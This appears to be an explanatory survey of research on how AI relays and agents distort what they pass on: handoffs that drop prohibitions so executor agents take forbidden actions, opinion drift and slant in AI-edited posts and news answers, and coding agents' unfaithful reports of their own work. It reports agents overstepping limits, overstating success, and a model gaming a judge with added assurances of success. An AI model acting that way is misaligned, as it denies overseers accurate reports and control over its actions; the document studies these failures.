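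Wording a rule as strongly as possible isn't a reliable remedy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models kept to a developer's rule when a user's request conflicted with it. Stricter wording raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%, but the strictest version lowered it to 85.0%, with DeepSeek V3.1 falling from 88.6% to 41.1%.

With only the stop, Colin would know not to send the summary, but not what he was waiting for or who could release it. He might hold it back for weeks, or accept a colleague's word that it was fine. (Whether he should believe a relayed report of Dana's approval is a question of attribution.) Restoring the prerequisite alone did little to prevent the wrong action, and restoring the authority alone did less than restoring the stop, but a recipient needs both to know when the rule no longer applies.

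### Checking permission at the last moment

A system can also leave the message unchanged and make the executor check before acting. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 64 damaged handoffs, running each handoff through two executor setups.

| Remedy | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen | Handoffs still deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6–7% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
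| Restore all four fields | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Restore everything except the stop | 40.6% | 7.0% | Not comparable |
| Tell the executor to check visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| Give it the result of a permission lookup | 82.8% | 0.0% | 95.3% |

Restoring everything except the stop worked much better than restoring the prerequisite alone, because the executor still received a fallback and a statement of which action was forbidden. Whenever the researchers inserted a fallback, they also replaced the handoff's recommended action, so the improvement doesn't come from the added sentence alone. When they left out any one of the other three fields instead of the stop, the executor took no forbidden actions.

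For a single decision, checking with Dana is almost as good as correcting the assistant's message. If Colin asks her before he sends anything, it doesn't matter that the message was misleading. But if he forwards it to a colleague who doesn't ask, the colleague could send the summary. Correcting the message would also protect the colleague and anyone else who later works from it.

The check can catch an error that nobody noticed in the handoff, whereas repair requires someone to know the original rule. Both were easier in these experiments than they would be in most workplaces, because the researchers had the correct fields ready to insert and the prompts for the checks displayed possible fallbacks.

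### How much depends on the experiment

The rates in these experiments can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary office work. The tasks were synthetic, with permissions that never changed and a short list of possible actions. Most of the handoff conditions deliberately introduced a reason to proceed, such as a deadline or an apparent consensus, and the executor saw some of that pressure as well. An executor told to trust the handoff will also tend to repeat its errors, although many real subagents are in a similar position because they have no other source of information.

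Results differed greatly between models. Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning deactivated 64.8% of blockers and chose the forbidden action in 58.3% of runs. GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% and never chose the forbidden action. Reasoning before answering did not reliably protect the blockers. In a smaller set of 68 runs per configuration, GPT-5.4 deactivated 2.9% without reasoning and 17.6% with it.

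The measurement seems fairly reliable. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. Their majority agreed with the original checker about 93% of the time on whether the blocker still worked, but only 65% of the time on whether the handoff named the responsible authority, so the finer results about that field are less certain. All the judges were language models, so they may share blind spots.

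In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether pressure is necessary. They gave five models legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces, such as restoring a broken online service. In some runs, the software replaced the agent's history with a progress summary that left out the limits on its authority. In some, the agent had access to a tool whose use would break those limits. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed. The table shows how often agents took an unauthorised action that had a real effect in the simulation.

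| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits omitted | 0% | 55.0% |

Pressure to finish mattered much less than whether the limits were included. When the limits were omitted and a forbidden action was available, pressure raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. In ten further kinds of task, all under pressure, agents broke the omitted limits in 62% of runs. When the researchers restored the original limits and changed nothing else, the rate was 0%.

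So executors don't need much pressure to break a rule that has been dropped from their instructions. But Ying and colleagues pressured the executor, whereas Sun and colleagues mainly pressured the agent that writes the handoff. It remains unclear how often a writer under no pressure would weaken the rule.

Ying and colleagues do not measure how often a summary would drop a limit by itself, because they removed the limits on purpose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in 44 real coding sessions, compaction lost 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6.2% of feature requirements. Ying and colleagues call the violations "loss of control", which is perhaps a little strong for an agent that uses an available tool after the software has deleted the rule against using it.

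### Rules across a longer chain of delegation

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "constraint drift" for the wider problem of safety rules losing force as work passes through agents, memory and tools. Their definition of force is stricter than the one based on permitted actions. Under it, a rule has force if it is available when the agent acts, is tied to the authority under which the agent acts, can be checked against the action's effects, and can be reconstructed afterwards.

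One form of drift occurs when permissions expand during delegation. An agent with permission to inspect a system hands the job to another agent, which takes this as permission to edit the system. For example, Ines might ask an orchestrator to look into the three bids, and the orchestrator might assign a subagent to "deal with the bids". If the subagent rejects a vendor, it has followed its assignment, but nobody with the authority to reject vendors made the decision.

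Li and colleagues argue for this mostly by example. Their only data come from a replay of 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a collection of tests for leaks of private information. Filtering the final answers reduced the share of runs with leaks in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9%, but private information still appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs. The replay supports the point that an acceptable final result can hide an earlier failure, but it doesn't test whether permissions widen as agents delegate work.

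Restrictions can also get lost on the way back to the orchestrator. In a case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator asked another agent for figures from the World Bank's website. The site's policy for automated visitors blocked the page, but the agent didn't report this. The orchestrator kept sending it back to the same blocked page.

An agent that receives a rule directly is much more likely to follow it. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) put a rule in an agent's own standing instructions and then had other agents encourage it to break the rule. Depending on the model, the agent broke the rule in only 0.9% to 10.1% of its turns. This suggests that the trouble in Sun and colleagues' handoffs comes more from how the rule reaches the executor than from a tendency to disobey rules.

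An agent can stop following an instruction during a long session even if it received the instruction directly. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested arbitrary style rules that agents read near the start. Prohibitions such as "never use bullet points" lost their effect, but agents kept following requirements to include something. No relay had reworded either kind of rule, so an agent with a lot of other text to process might eventually stop following even an exact copy of Ines's rule.

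The shape of the network also affects how much information is lost. Mazumder and colleagues planted an identifier in one agent's message and searched for it downstream. Where an agent had to merge messages from several others, the identifier disappeared 1.6 to 5 times as often per hop as in a simple chain. An orchestrator might likewise lose Ines's rule if only one of three subagents reports it and the orchestrator bases its plan on what the reports have in common. Because the search counted only exact matches, it can show that merging loses information, but not whether agents still follow a prohibition that survives the merge.

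## Opinion that the relay adds or shifts

Ines's assistant made her tentative view of Brightwell's support firmer and added its own opinion that the price was "competitive". Anyone who compared the two texts would notice both changes, but some distortions of opinion are visible only across many messages or in what a relay left out.

| What the relay does | An invented example | What a checker has to compare |
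|---|---|---|
| Inserts a judgement | "Brightwell's quote is $48,200, which is competitive." | One message with its original |
| Changes the strength of an opinion | "Ines is convinced that Brightwell's support is weak." | One message with its original |
| Pushes opinions in one direction | Over a year, small vendors come out slightly worse than the senders described them | Many messages with their originals |
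| Selects with a slant | Colin receives two complaints about Brightwell and none of the praise | The message with everything the relay could have passed on |

A relay can have one of these faults without another. For example, if it makes every opinion firmer, both for and against, it changes their strength without favouring a side. A relay that passes on only the complaints may still quote them word for word.

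### From a stance to an argument and back

In their study of stance drift, Liu and colleagues mostly found changes in the strength of a stance. They took 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax". In one call, a model argued for one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", in at most 100 words. In a second call, the same model had to identify the stance from the argument. They repeated this 100 times for every stance on every proposition.

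The results form a five-by-five transition matrix. $T_{ij}$ is the probability that a message that starts with stance $i$ ends with stance $j$, so each row adds up to 1. A perfect relay would have a 1 in every diagonal cell. Each cell in the table is labeled with its kind of drift, and the diagonal shows GPT-5.4's average results.

| Starting stance | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
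|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | **0.996** | moderation | moderation to neutral | flipping | flipping |
| Agree | polarisation | **0.147** | moderation to neutral | flipping | flipping |
| Neutral | deviation from neutrality | deviation from neutrality | **0.703** | deviation from neutrality | deviation from neutrality |
| Disagree | flipping | flipping | moderation to neutral | **0.136** | polarisation |
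| Disagree strongly | flipping | flipping | moderation to neutral | moderation | **0.982** |

The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the average of the diagonal:

$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} T_{ii} = \frac{0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982}{5} \approx 0.593.$$

Picking stances at random would give 0.2. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7 with the standard prompts, and the best, GPT-4.1, reached 0.686.

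GPT-5.4 almost always preserved a strong stance but rarely preserved a moderate one. About 82% of its moderate messages came out as the strong stance on the same side, while fewer than 1% of its strong messages came out as moderate. Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays moved assertive texts the other way, towards moderate certainty, but those relays rewrote existing text instead of arguing from a label.

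The SPR gives all five stances equal weight, but real senders won't be spread evenly across them. If 30% of senders agreed, 30% disagreed, 10% were neutral and 15% held each of the two strong views, GPT-5.4 would preserve only about 45% of their stances.

### How much of this drift is real

"Agree" and "agree strongly" are hard to tell apart, especially in 100 words. The prompt also told the first call not to mention the stance's label, which discourages the plainest way to express a moderate view, such as "I'm somewhat in favour." A writer told to agree might reasonably produce a one-sided argument, which a reader might reasonably call strong.

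The published averages also allow a second score that ignores this line, which helps show how much the results depend on it. This score counts a message as preserved if it stays on the same side, whatever its strength. Random picks would score 0.36.

| Model | Exact stance preserved (SPR) | Side preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.683 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.673 | 0.85 |
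| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.519 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.438 | 0.68 |

GPT-5.4 moves from fourth place to second, and most of the apparent failures were changes in the strength of the sender's opinion. The best models would be fairly reliable for a recipient who only wants to know whether the sender is for or against something. The weaker models still reversed the sender's position, or gave a neutral sender an opinion, often enough to matter.

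Liu and colleagues defend the finer scale by noting that polarisation exceeded moderation in all nine models. If the models had merely found strength hard to judge, they argue, the errors would have been about equal in both directions. The asymmetry rules out random confusion, but a reader who calls every one-sided argument strong would also produce it.

A small test with human readers gives better support. Nine people, working without AI, read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether society should abandon AI. For the arguments written to express "disagree", the majority of readers never chose "disagree strongly", but GPT-5.4 consistently did. So these arguments expressed the intended strength, and the model misjudged it when reading them.

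The "agree" arguments failed earlier, when GPT-5.4 wrote them. It had been told to agree that the use of AI should be abandoned, but most human readers took each of its 20 arguments as disagreeing. No reader, human or machine, could have recovered the sender's position from them. This proposition was an unusually bad case, as the model flipped only about 8% of its "agree" messages over all 112 propositions.

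Individual readers matched the majority's choice 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the model. The readers had a slight advantage because each reader's own vote counted toward determining the majority.

Most of the remedies had very little effect. GPT-4o-mini started at 0.570 and stayed between 0.569 and 0.589 when researchers shuffled the options, gave it examples, made it name the stance before choosing a letter, or asked it to check its work. The examples were a weak test because the three of them showed strong agreement, strong disagreement and neutrality, but not a moderate stance, which was the kind of example the model most needed.

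With GPT-5.4, an instruction to check and revise raised the SPR from 0.593 to 0.613, and telling the model to check as an impartial third party raised it to 0.637. Also letting the model reason at medium effort before answering raised the SPR to 0.775. The rates for "agree" and "disagree" messages rose to 0.722 and 0.666, but the rate for neutral messages fell from 0.721 to 0.607. The researchers didn't test reasoning without the instruction to check, so reasoning alone might account for most of the gain.

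A bigger limitation is that the source here is a label, such as "agree", and the AI has to invent the reasons. Ines, by contrast, writes a sentence that already contains "may", "a bit" and "only two cases", and she can read her assistant's version before it goes out.

### Edits to posts that people wrote

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts with a language model. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested how this kind of editing affects opinions. They asked nine models to improve the writing in people's Twitter posts while preserving the author's voice and meaning. The posts covered six contested subjects: abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

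To score opinions, the researchers built five classifiers for each subject. A classifier turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the average embeddings of posts for and against. The result runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If a post scores $x$ before editing and $y$ afterwards, the bias is

$$\beta = y - x.$$

The sample was balanced between the two sides, so an editor that only made everyone milder, or everyone firmer, would have an average bias close to zero. An average clearly above or below zero means the editor pushed posts toward one side. The researchers left out edits that moved a post to the opposite side, since an author would be unlikely to publish one, but including them gave similar results.

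Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, shifted posts on all six subjects, against atheism and in favour of the other five. The patterns were broadly similar for the other models and in a second task, where models drafted posts from single-sentence arguments on subjects such as gun control and nuclear energy.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then had each model write its own statement on each subject, and scored these statements in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias of its edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth (0.17) of the variation in bias. Atheism is a clear exception, because the models' own statements favoured it while their edits went against it. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor predictor of how it will change other people's messages.

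Political leanings can't explain the whole pattern, because Gemma shifted posts towards supporting both Clinton and Trump. Politeness may explain some of the effect, since removing the insults from an attack on a candidate makes the text look more like support. It could also explain the result for atheism, if many of the posts in favour of atheism mock religion and many of those against it are devotional.

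But the measure reflects more than tone. When the researchers put a conservative viewpoint into a model's instructions, its push in favour of abortion weakened, and with more conservative viewpoints it reversed. Whatever the cause, softening an author's attack changes the stance the text expresses, even if the editor meant only to improve the style.

### How a small push can grow in a network

An author may not notice if an AI model slightly shifts the opinion in one post, but if the same model edits for millions of people, they will all read slightly shifted versions of one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this effect by adding an AI editor to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread.

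In that model, every person has an opinion between 0 and 1 and revises it in rounds. The new opinion is a weighted average of the person's starting opinion and the opinions they hear from others. With the editor in between, people hear the edited opinion $f(x)$ instead of $x$:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t)), \qquad f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is person $i$'s stubbornness, the weight they give to their starting opinion, and $W_{ij}$ is the share of outside influence on person $i$ that comes from person $j$. The editor leaves the opinion $\nu$ unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards it, like an attractor in repeated retelling. The pull weakens as $m$ approaches 1.

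Take a population in which everyone starts at 0.4 with a stubbornness of 0.3, and an editor with $m = 0.8$ and $\nu = 0.7$ (all invented numbers). A single edit turns 0.4 into

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.46,$$

a shift of 0.06. People who read posts at 0.46 revise their own opinion to $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.46 = 0.442$. They write their next posts from there, the editor raises those to about 0.494, and opinions rise again to about 0.466. The process settles at the opinion $x$ that another round would leave unchanged:

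$$x = 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7\,(0.8x + 0.14) = 0.218 + 0.56x, \qquad x = \frac{0.218}{0.44} \approx 0.495.$$

So opinion rises by about 0.095, from 0.4 to about 0.495, which is roughly 1.6 times the effect of one edit. The posts people read are higher still, at about 0.536. Without the editor, everyone would have stayed at 0.4.

The factor of 1.6 follows from a short calculation. Let $B = (1-m)(\nu - x(0))$ be the shift from a single edit and $d$ the final change of opinion. An edited post then lies $md + B$ above the starting opinion, and people give it a weight of $1-\lambda$, so

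$$d = (1-\lambda)(md + B), \qquad d = \frac{1-\lambda}{1 - m(1-\lambda)}\,B.$$

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the same factor applies to the average opinion even if people start with different views, provided everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much total influence as they receive. The network amplifies the bias only if $m(1-\lambda) > \lambda$. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the final change in the example would be 0.05, less than the shift from a single edit. As stubbornness approaches zero, everyone ends up close to 0.7, the editor's neutral point.

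The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the edits they had measured for Gemma. When 60% of users relied on the editor, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single round of editing, the highest ratio among the settings they tried. The effect was generally strongest when users were least stubborn.

Nobody has observed this amplification in a real population. The model assumes that readers take an edited post at face value and that authors never tone an edit down. If readers discounted posts that sound machine-polished, the effect would be smaller. Opposing biases among editors would also partly cancel out, but the models in the study were mostly biased in the same directions, perhaps because they were trained on much the same text.

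### A slant from one line of instructions

A relay's slant may also come from the company that deploys it. The "Explain this post" feature on the social network X uses xAI's model Grok to give readers background on someone else's post. X publishes the instructions Grok receives, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature and change its instructions one at a time.

Researchers asked Grok to explain 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, five times each. Each explanation contained three claims, making 1,170 in all. Another model judged which side, if either, each claim supported. For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion rights, more than half supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers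 estimated the gap in support between the two sides at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the two sets of posts may have differed in other ways, such as how many made factual claims. The researchers then ran a more convincing test, using the same posts throughout and removing each of the four guidelines in turn. One guideline told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). Including it widened the gap by 20 points, and without it the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. None of the other three had a comparable effect, although one made Grok's claims more neutral overall.

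The slant here comes mainly from the choice of claims. Even if every claim about a post were true, readers would still find more support for one side than for the other. They know that the explanation comes from Grok, so they won't mistake it for the words of the post's author. The audit covers only one subject and a small set of posts, but it suggests that anyone checking a relay for slant should read its instructions as well as test its model.

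### Opinions added to the news

AI assistants relay journalists' work when they answer questions about current events. Public broadcasters object when an assistant adds an opinion to that work, because the audience may think the opinion is the broadcaster's. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, therefore scored "editorialisation" as a separate fault in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They defined it as words that imply a point of view or value judgement absent from the cited source.

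The study covered 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, and told them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Its journalists then rated the answers. The table shows the share of answers with a significant problem of each kind.

| Kind of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
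|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Editorialisation attributed to the broadcaster | 6% |
| Any of these | 45% |

The figure for editorialisation covers only the 2,221 answers that used or claimed to use the broadcaster's material, and 141 of those had a significant problem. Gemini had the highest rate, at 11%, and accounted for more than 40% of these cases. In one answer, Perplexity said that Donald Trump had calculated tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", but neither of the two reports it cited described the formula that way. ChatGPT attributed the words "simplistic" and "flawed" to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither.

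This rate probably understates how often the assistants added opinions, because it leaves out any opinion that a reader wouldn't attribute to the broadcaster. The raters also had an interest in the result, since they were journalists judging whether an assistant had damaged their own employer's reputation. Some were strict, such as those at the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO, who objected to the word "positive" in a sentence about steps against climate change. The rate ranged from 2% to 15% across broadcasters, and BBC/EBU acknowledge that differences in how journalists applied the scale may explain part of this variation.

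The answers date from May and June 2025, so the models that gave them are now more than a year old. This was the second round of the research, after one the BBC published alone in February 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, so the current rate may be lower still. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in July 2026. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 found results similar to those of the international study.

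An assistant also shapes the news by choosing its sources. In *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, Google's AI Overview used the BBC for 52.5% of news queries and Perplexity did so for 36%, while ChatGPT used the BBC less than GB News or Al Jazeera. The reasons are partly commercial, since some publishers have licensing agreements with AI companies, while the BBC has tried to block those companies from its content. A different mix of outlets doesn't by itself prove a slant, but any slant could arise without the model favouring a side.

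Readers seldom check a chatbot's answer against the original source. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

### Softening that improves a conversation

Some changes to a message seem to help the people talking. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, a language model suggested rephrasings to people who were discussing politics. The suggestions restated what the other person had said, acknowledged their view or made the wording more polite. According to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), the other participants rated these conversations more highly, and the rephrasings didn't systematically shift anyone's position on policy.

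Huq and colleagues tested whether such help also affects whom people choose to talk to. They recruited 711 Americans to discuss controversial subjects online in groups of three or four. The discussion had four three-minute rounds, and participants could switch groups as they went. In one condition, the AI suggested messages based only on the participant's own stance. In another, it also considered the views of the other group members. Participants could ignore the suggestions, and many used few or none.

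People who received suggestions based only on their own stance remained about as separated by opinion as before. When the suggestions took the others into account, the separation decreased significantly, conversations were more positive, and groups with mixed opinions held together better.

In a supplementary experiment, the researchers tested whether people could follow the same advice without AI. They told participants directly to take the others' views into account, and found no detectable effect on how the groups formed. This fits earlier research in which people struggled to be receptive during a disagreement even when they meant to be. However, the instructed participants took part in a separate experiment, and the instruction may have had an effect that the researchers didn't detect.

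These are good reasons not to treat every change of tone as damage, but they don't show that the messages were faithful. A conversation can go well while the people in it misjudge each other's views. The participants kept their positions on policy, so the rephrasings didn't persuade them, but each may still have misunderstood how strongly the other disagreed. A study could test for stance drift between real people by asking each participant to state the other's position and comparing the answer with the other's own account.

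### When rewriting is legitimate

Suppose Colin tells his assistant, "Thursday is ridiculous. I can't have this before Monday. Make it nicer." The assistant might send Ines either of these:

> I know you need this soon, but I can't have it ready before Monday.

> Thursday may be a bit tight, but I'll see what I can do.

Both versions are nicer than his original message. The first drops his anger, as he asked, and keeps his refusal, but it adds a sympathetic clause he didn't write. He should see that clause before the message goes out in his name. The second turns his refusal into something close to a promise, so Ines will plan for Thursday.

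If Colin approved the first version, it would become his own message, including the added clause. Approval works well for catching inserted judgements and large changes in strength, because the sender can see them in the draft. Suggestions that people can choose to send or not, like those in Huq and colleagues' experiment, are therefore much easier to defend than a relay that softens messages in transit.

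Asking authors to approve edits works less well against a small push that always goes the same way. An author who compares a draft at 0.40 with an edit at 0.46 may find the edit livelier and accept it, and so may everyone else. Each author agrees to a particular sentence without agreeing to move public opinion, and none can see the overall shift from their own posts. Detecting it requires comparing many edits with their originals. The company that runs the editor is in the best position to do this, and it could publish the results by subject so that users know what they are accepting.

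Ines also has an interest in knowing that an assistant softened Colin's message, because otherwise she may conclude from its warmth that he is happy with the deadline. A note that the assistant changed the tone and that Colin approved it would help her more than a general label such as "written with AI", which doesn't show which parts to discount. Disclosure may make her view the message less favourably, since Huq and colleagues cite research in which people rated messages lower when they thought AI had been involved. But if a softened message only works when the recipient doesn't know it was softened, it depends on her misunderstanding the sender.

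A shift in opinion is easier to accept when an AI drafts a joint statement. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator that combined a small group's views into statements the members could endorse, and it increased agreement among them. The mediator changed people's positions, which would be a serious fault in a messenger. But a mediator has a different job, and nobody need mistake its proposal for a message from one of the members.

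Tsirtsis and colleagues read European law as requiring little disclosure of everyday rewriting. The EU's AI Act requires those who use AI to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as news agencies, to label AI-generated text. The researchers think it unlikely that an online platform would usually fall under this duty. They also doubt that a gradual shift in users' opinions would count as a "systemic risk", which the Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce.

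## Relays with a stake: agents reporting on their own work

A coding agent that writes "The bug is fixed and all tests pass" is describing its own work, which often nobody else followed, and the user will accept or reject the result based partly on that report. Ines's assistant, by contrast, had nothing to gain by calling Brightwell's price "competitive", and AI editors can slant people's posts without any interest in the outcome.

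Training can lead an agent to make false reports even if the agent doesn't want approval. Developers train agents partly by scoring their finished jobs. If the grader relies on the agent's report, a failed job reported as finished can score as well as a successful one, and training then reinforces whatever led to the false report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite an example from Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model had to predict what software tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate. In another test they cite, the judge was harder to sway, and a fixed persuasive text that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of its comparisons.

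### Error, overstatement and deception

Suppose Ines asks an agent to get Dana's approval for the vendor summary, and the agent reports, without grounds, "Dana has approved the summary." This report could have different causes, and each takes different evidence to prove.

| | What happened before the report | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent mistook Dana's approval of last year's summary for approval of this one | A record that contradicts the claim |
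| Overstatement | Dana wrote "Looks fine so far", and the agent reported that as approval | A record of everything the agent had to go on, which supports only a weaker claim |
| Deception | Dana refused, and the agent reported approval so that Ines would count the job as done | Evidence that the agent had taken in the refusal, and that it made the claim for its effect on Ines |

An overstated claim may turn out to be true. If Dana had already decided to approve the summary, the agent's claim would have been correct, but the agent would still have lacked the evidence to make it.

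Deception is by far the hardest to establish. Finding Dana's refusal in the agent's context window isn't enough, because models can overlook text they have received. Finding a plan to mislead Ines in the agent's written reasoning would be stronger evidence, although that reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. A better test would keep the record fixed and change only what the agent stands to gain. If the agent reported the refusal correctly when nothing depended on its answer, but reported approval when a reward depended on it, it would no longer be a good explanation that the agent had overlooked the refusal.

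Yang and colleagues call a report unfaithful if it contains a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions and results. They do not test for intent, so the term covers errors and overstatements as well as any lies.

### What coding agents claimed

The researchers used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they started with 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reports. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem.

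An admission alone would be weak evidence, since models tend to give way when a user objects. The researchers therefore compared each claim with the recorded commands, outputs and files. The records were inconclusive for 56 of the 395 claims, which left 339.

| Class | Claims | Share of the 339 | Example from the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although some of the page's controls still lacked the change |
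| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when the directory held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | A suspected cause of silent audio, reported as the established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one class. Among the claims that overstated success, the most common fault was calling the work complete when a required part was missing (110 claims). In 71 claims, the work failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle. One agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100.

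The 69.3% covers only claims that a user challenged, and users have little reason to challenge an agent that undersells its work. The classification also has no class for understated success, so the figure doesn't prove that agents lean towards good news. Measuring a lean would require counting mistakes in both directions in reports that nobody had selected for being wrong.

To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took at most one report from each, which gave 435 work reports. One researcher compared each report with the record up to that point, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and 100 of those contained two or more. Failing to run a test did not make a report unfaithful unless the agent also claimed something the record didn't support.

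The rate for single claims is lower. The researchers also built an automatic detector and tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, or nearly six claims per report. Its published accuracy scores imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful. If the unfaithful claims were spread at random, about 70% of reports would contain at least one, so they must be concentrated in a minority of reports.

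The sample comes from developers who agreed to publish their logs, who are probably early adopters, and abandoned sessions may leave no log. The researchers therefore present the 37.2% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general.

### One report, step by step

One recorded case concerns a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a software project. A pull request follows one branch, or line of development, and in this case the branch was in a contributor's own copy of the project.

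1. The agent merged the changes it was supposed to deliver.
2. It ran 225 tests, which passed.
3. It pushed the result to a new branch in the main project, not to the contributor's branch that the pull request followed.
4. It reported "Done."
5. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts, and questioned the report.
6. The agent pushed again, this time to a branch with the expected name, but the pull request didn't change.
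7. It then discovered that it had been pushing to the wrong copy of the project. It pushed the changes to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request could now be merged.

All the work the agent did before writing "Done" was real, and rerunning the tests would have revealed nothing wrong. Its second push also failed, which suggests it had misunderstood where the branch was. That fits an honest mistake better than a lie, but the agent could have avoided the false report by checking the pull request first.

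A faithful report would have been only slightly longer: "I merged the changes, and 225 tests passed. I pushed the result to a new branch but haven't checked that the pull request has updated." Yang and colleagues suggest similar wording for an agent that had tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. In their version, the agent reports the test result and conditions, and adds that it hasn't yet checked startup in the real program.

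A reward for faithful reports also has to give credit for reporting real progress. If a grader only penalised false claims, an agent could score perfectly by claiming nothing, and the user would not learn that the tests had passed.

### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures described in Reddit posts into 23 categories. One is "execution misrepresentation", in which an agent gives a false account of what it did. For example, one user asked for changes to 15 files and later found that the agent hadn't updated one of them, although it had reported that it had.

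A language model found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 of the 163,487 posts, which date from January 2025 to June 2026. This category makes up 679 of those descriptions, or 10.3%. That is a share of the failures people described, not of the jobs agents carried out. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of jobs, including the many that went well and that nobody wrote about. The share also depends on how often people describe other failures. If complaints about slow agents doubled, the share would fall even if agents misreported their work just as often.

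Mittal and colleagues warn against using the posts to estimate how common a failure is. They showed 73 experienced users descriptions of failures and asked whether they had encountered them. The ranking of the 23 categories by these users' experience had almost no correlation with their ranking on Reddit (0.03).

The participants also rated execution misrepresentation as severe but hard to notice. Users can't report a false claim that they believed, so the posts probably miss many cases. A separate category, "deceptive optimization", accounts for 1.9% of the descriptions. It includes an agent that marked support tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed. Users' accounts of what an agent did can't establish that it meant to deceive anyone, despite the category's name.

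### What a biased source can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what happens when the source of a message has a stake in how the recipient responds. A sender knows something that the receiver doesn't and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because sending a message has no direct effect on either side's payoff and the receiver can't verify what it says. They analyse the model by finding its equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

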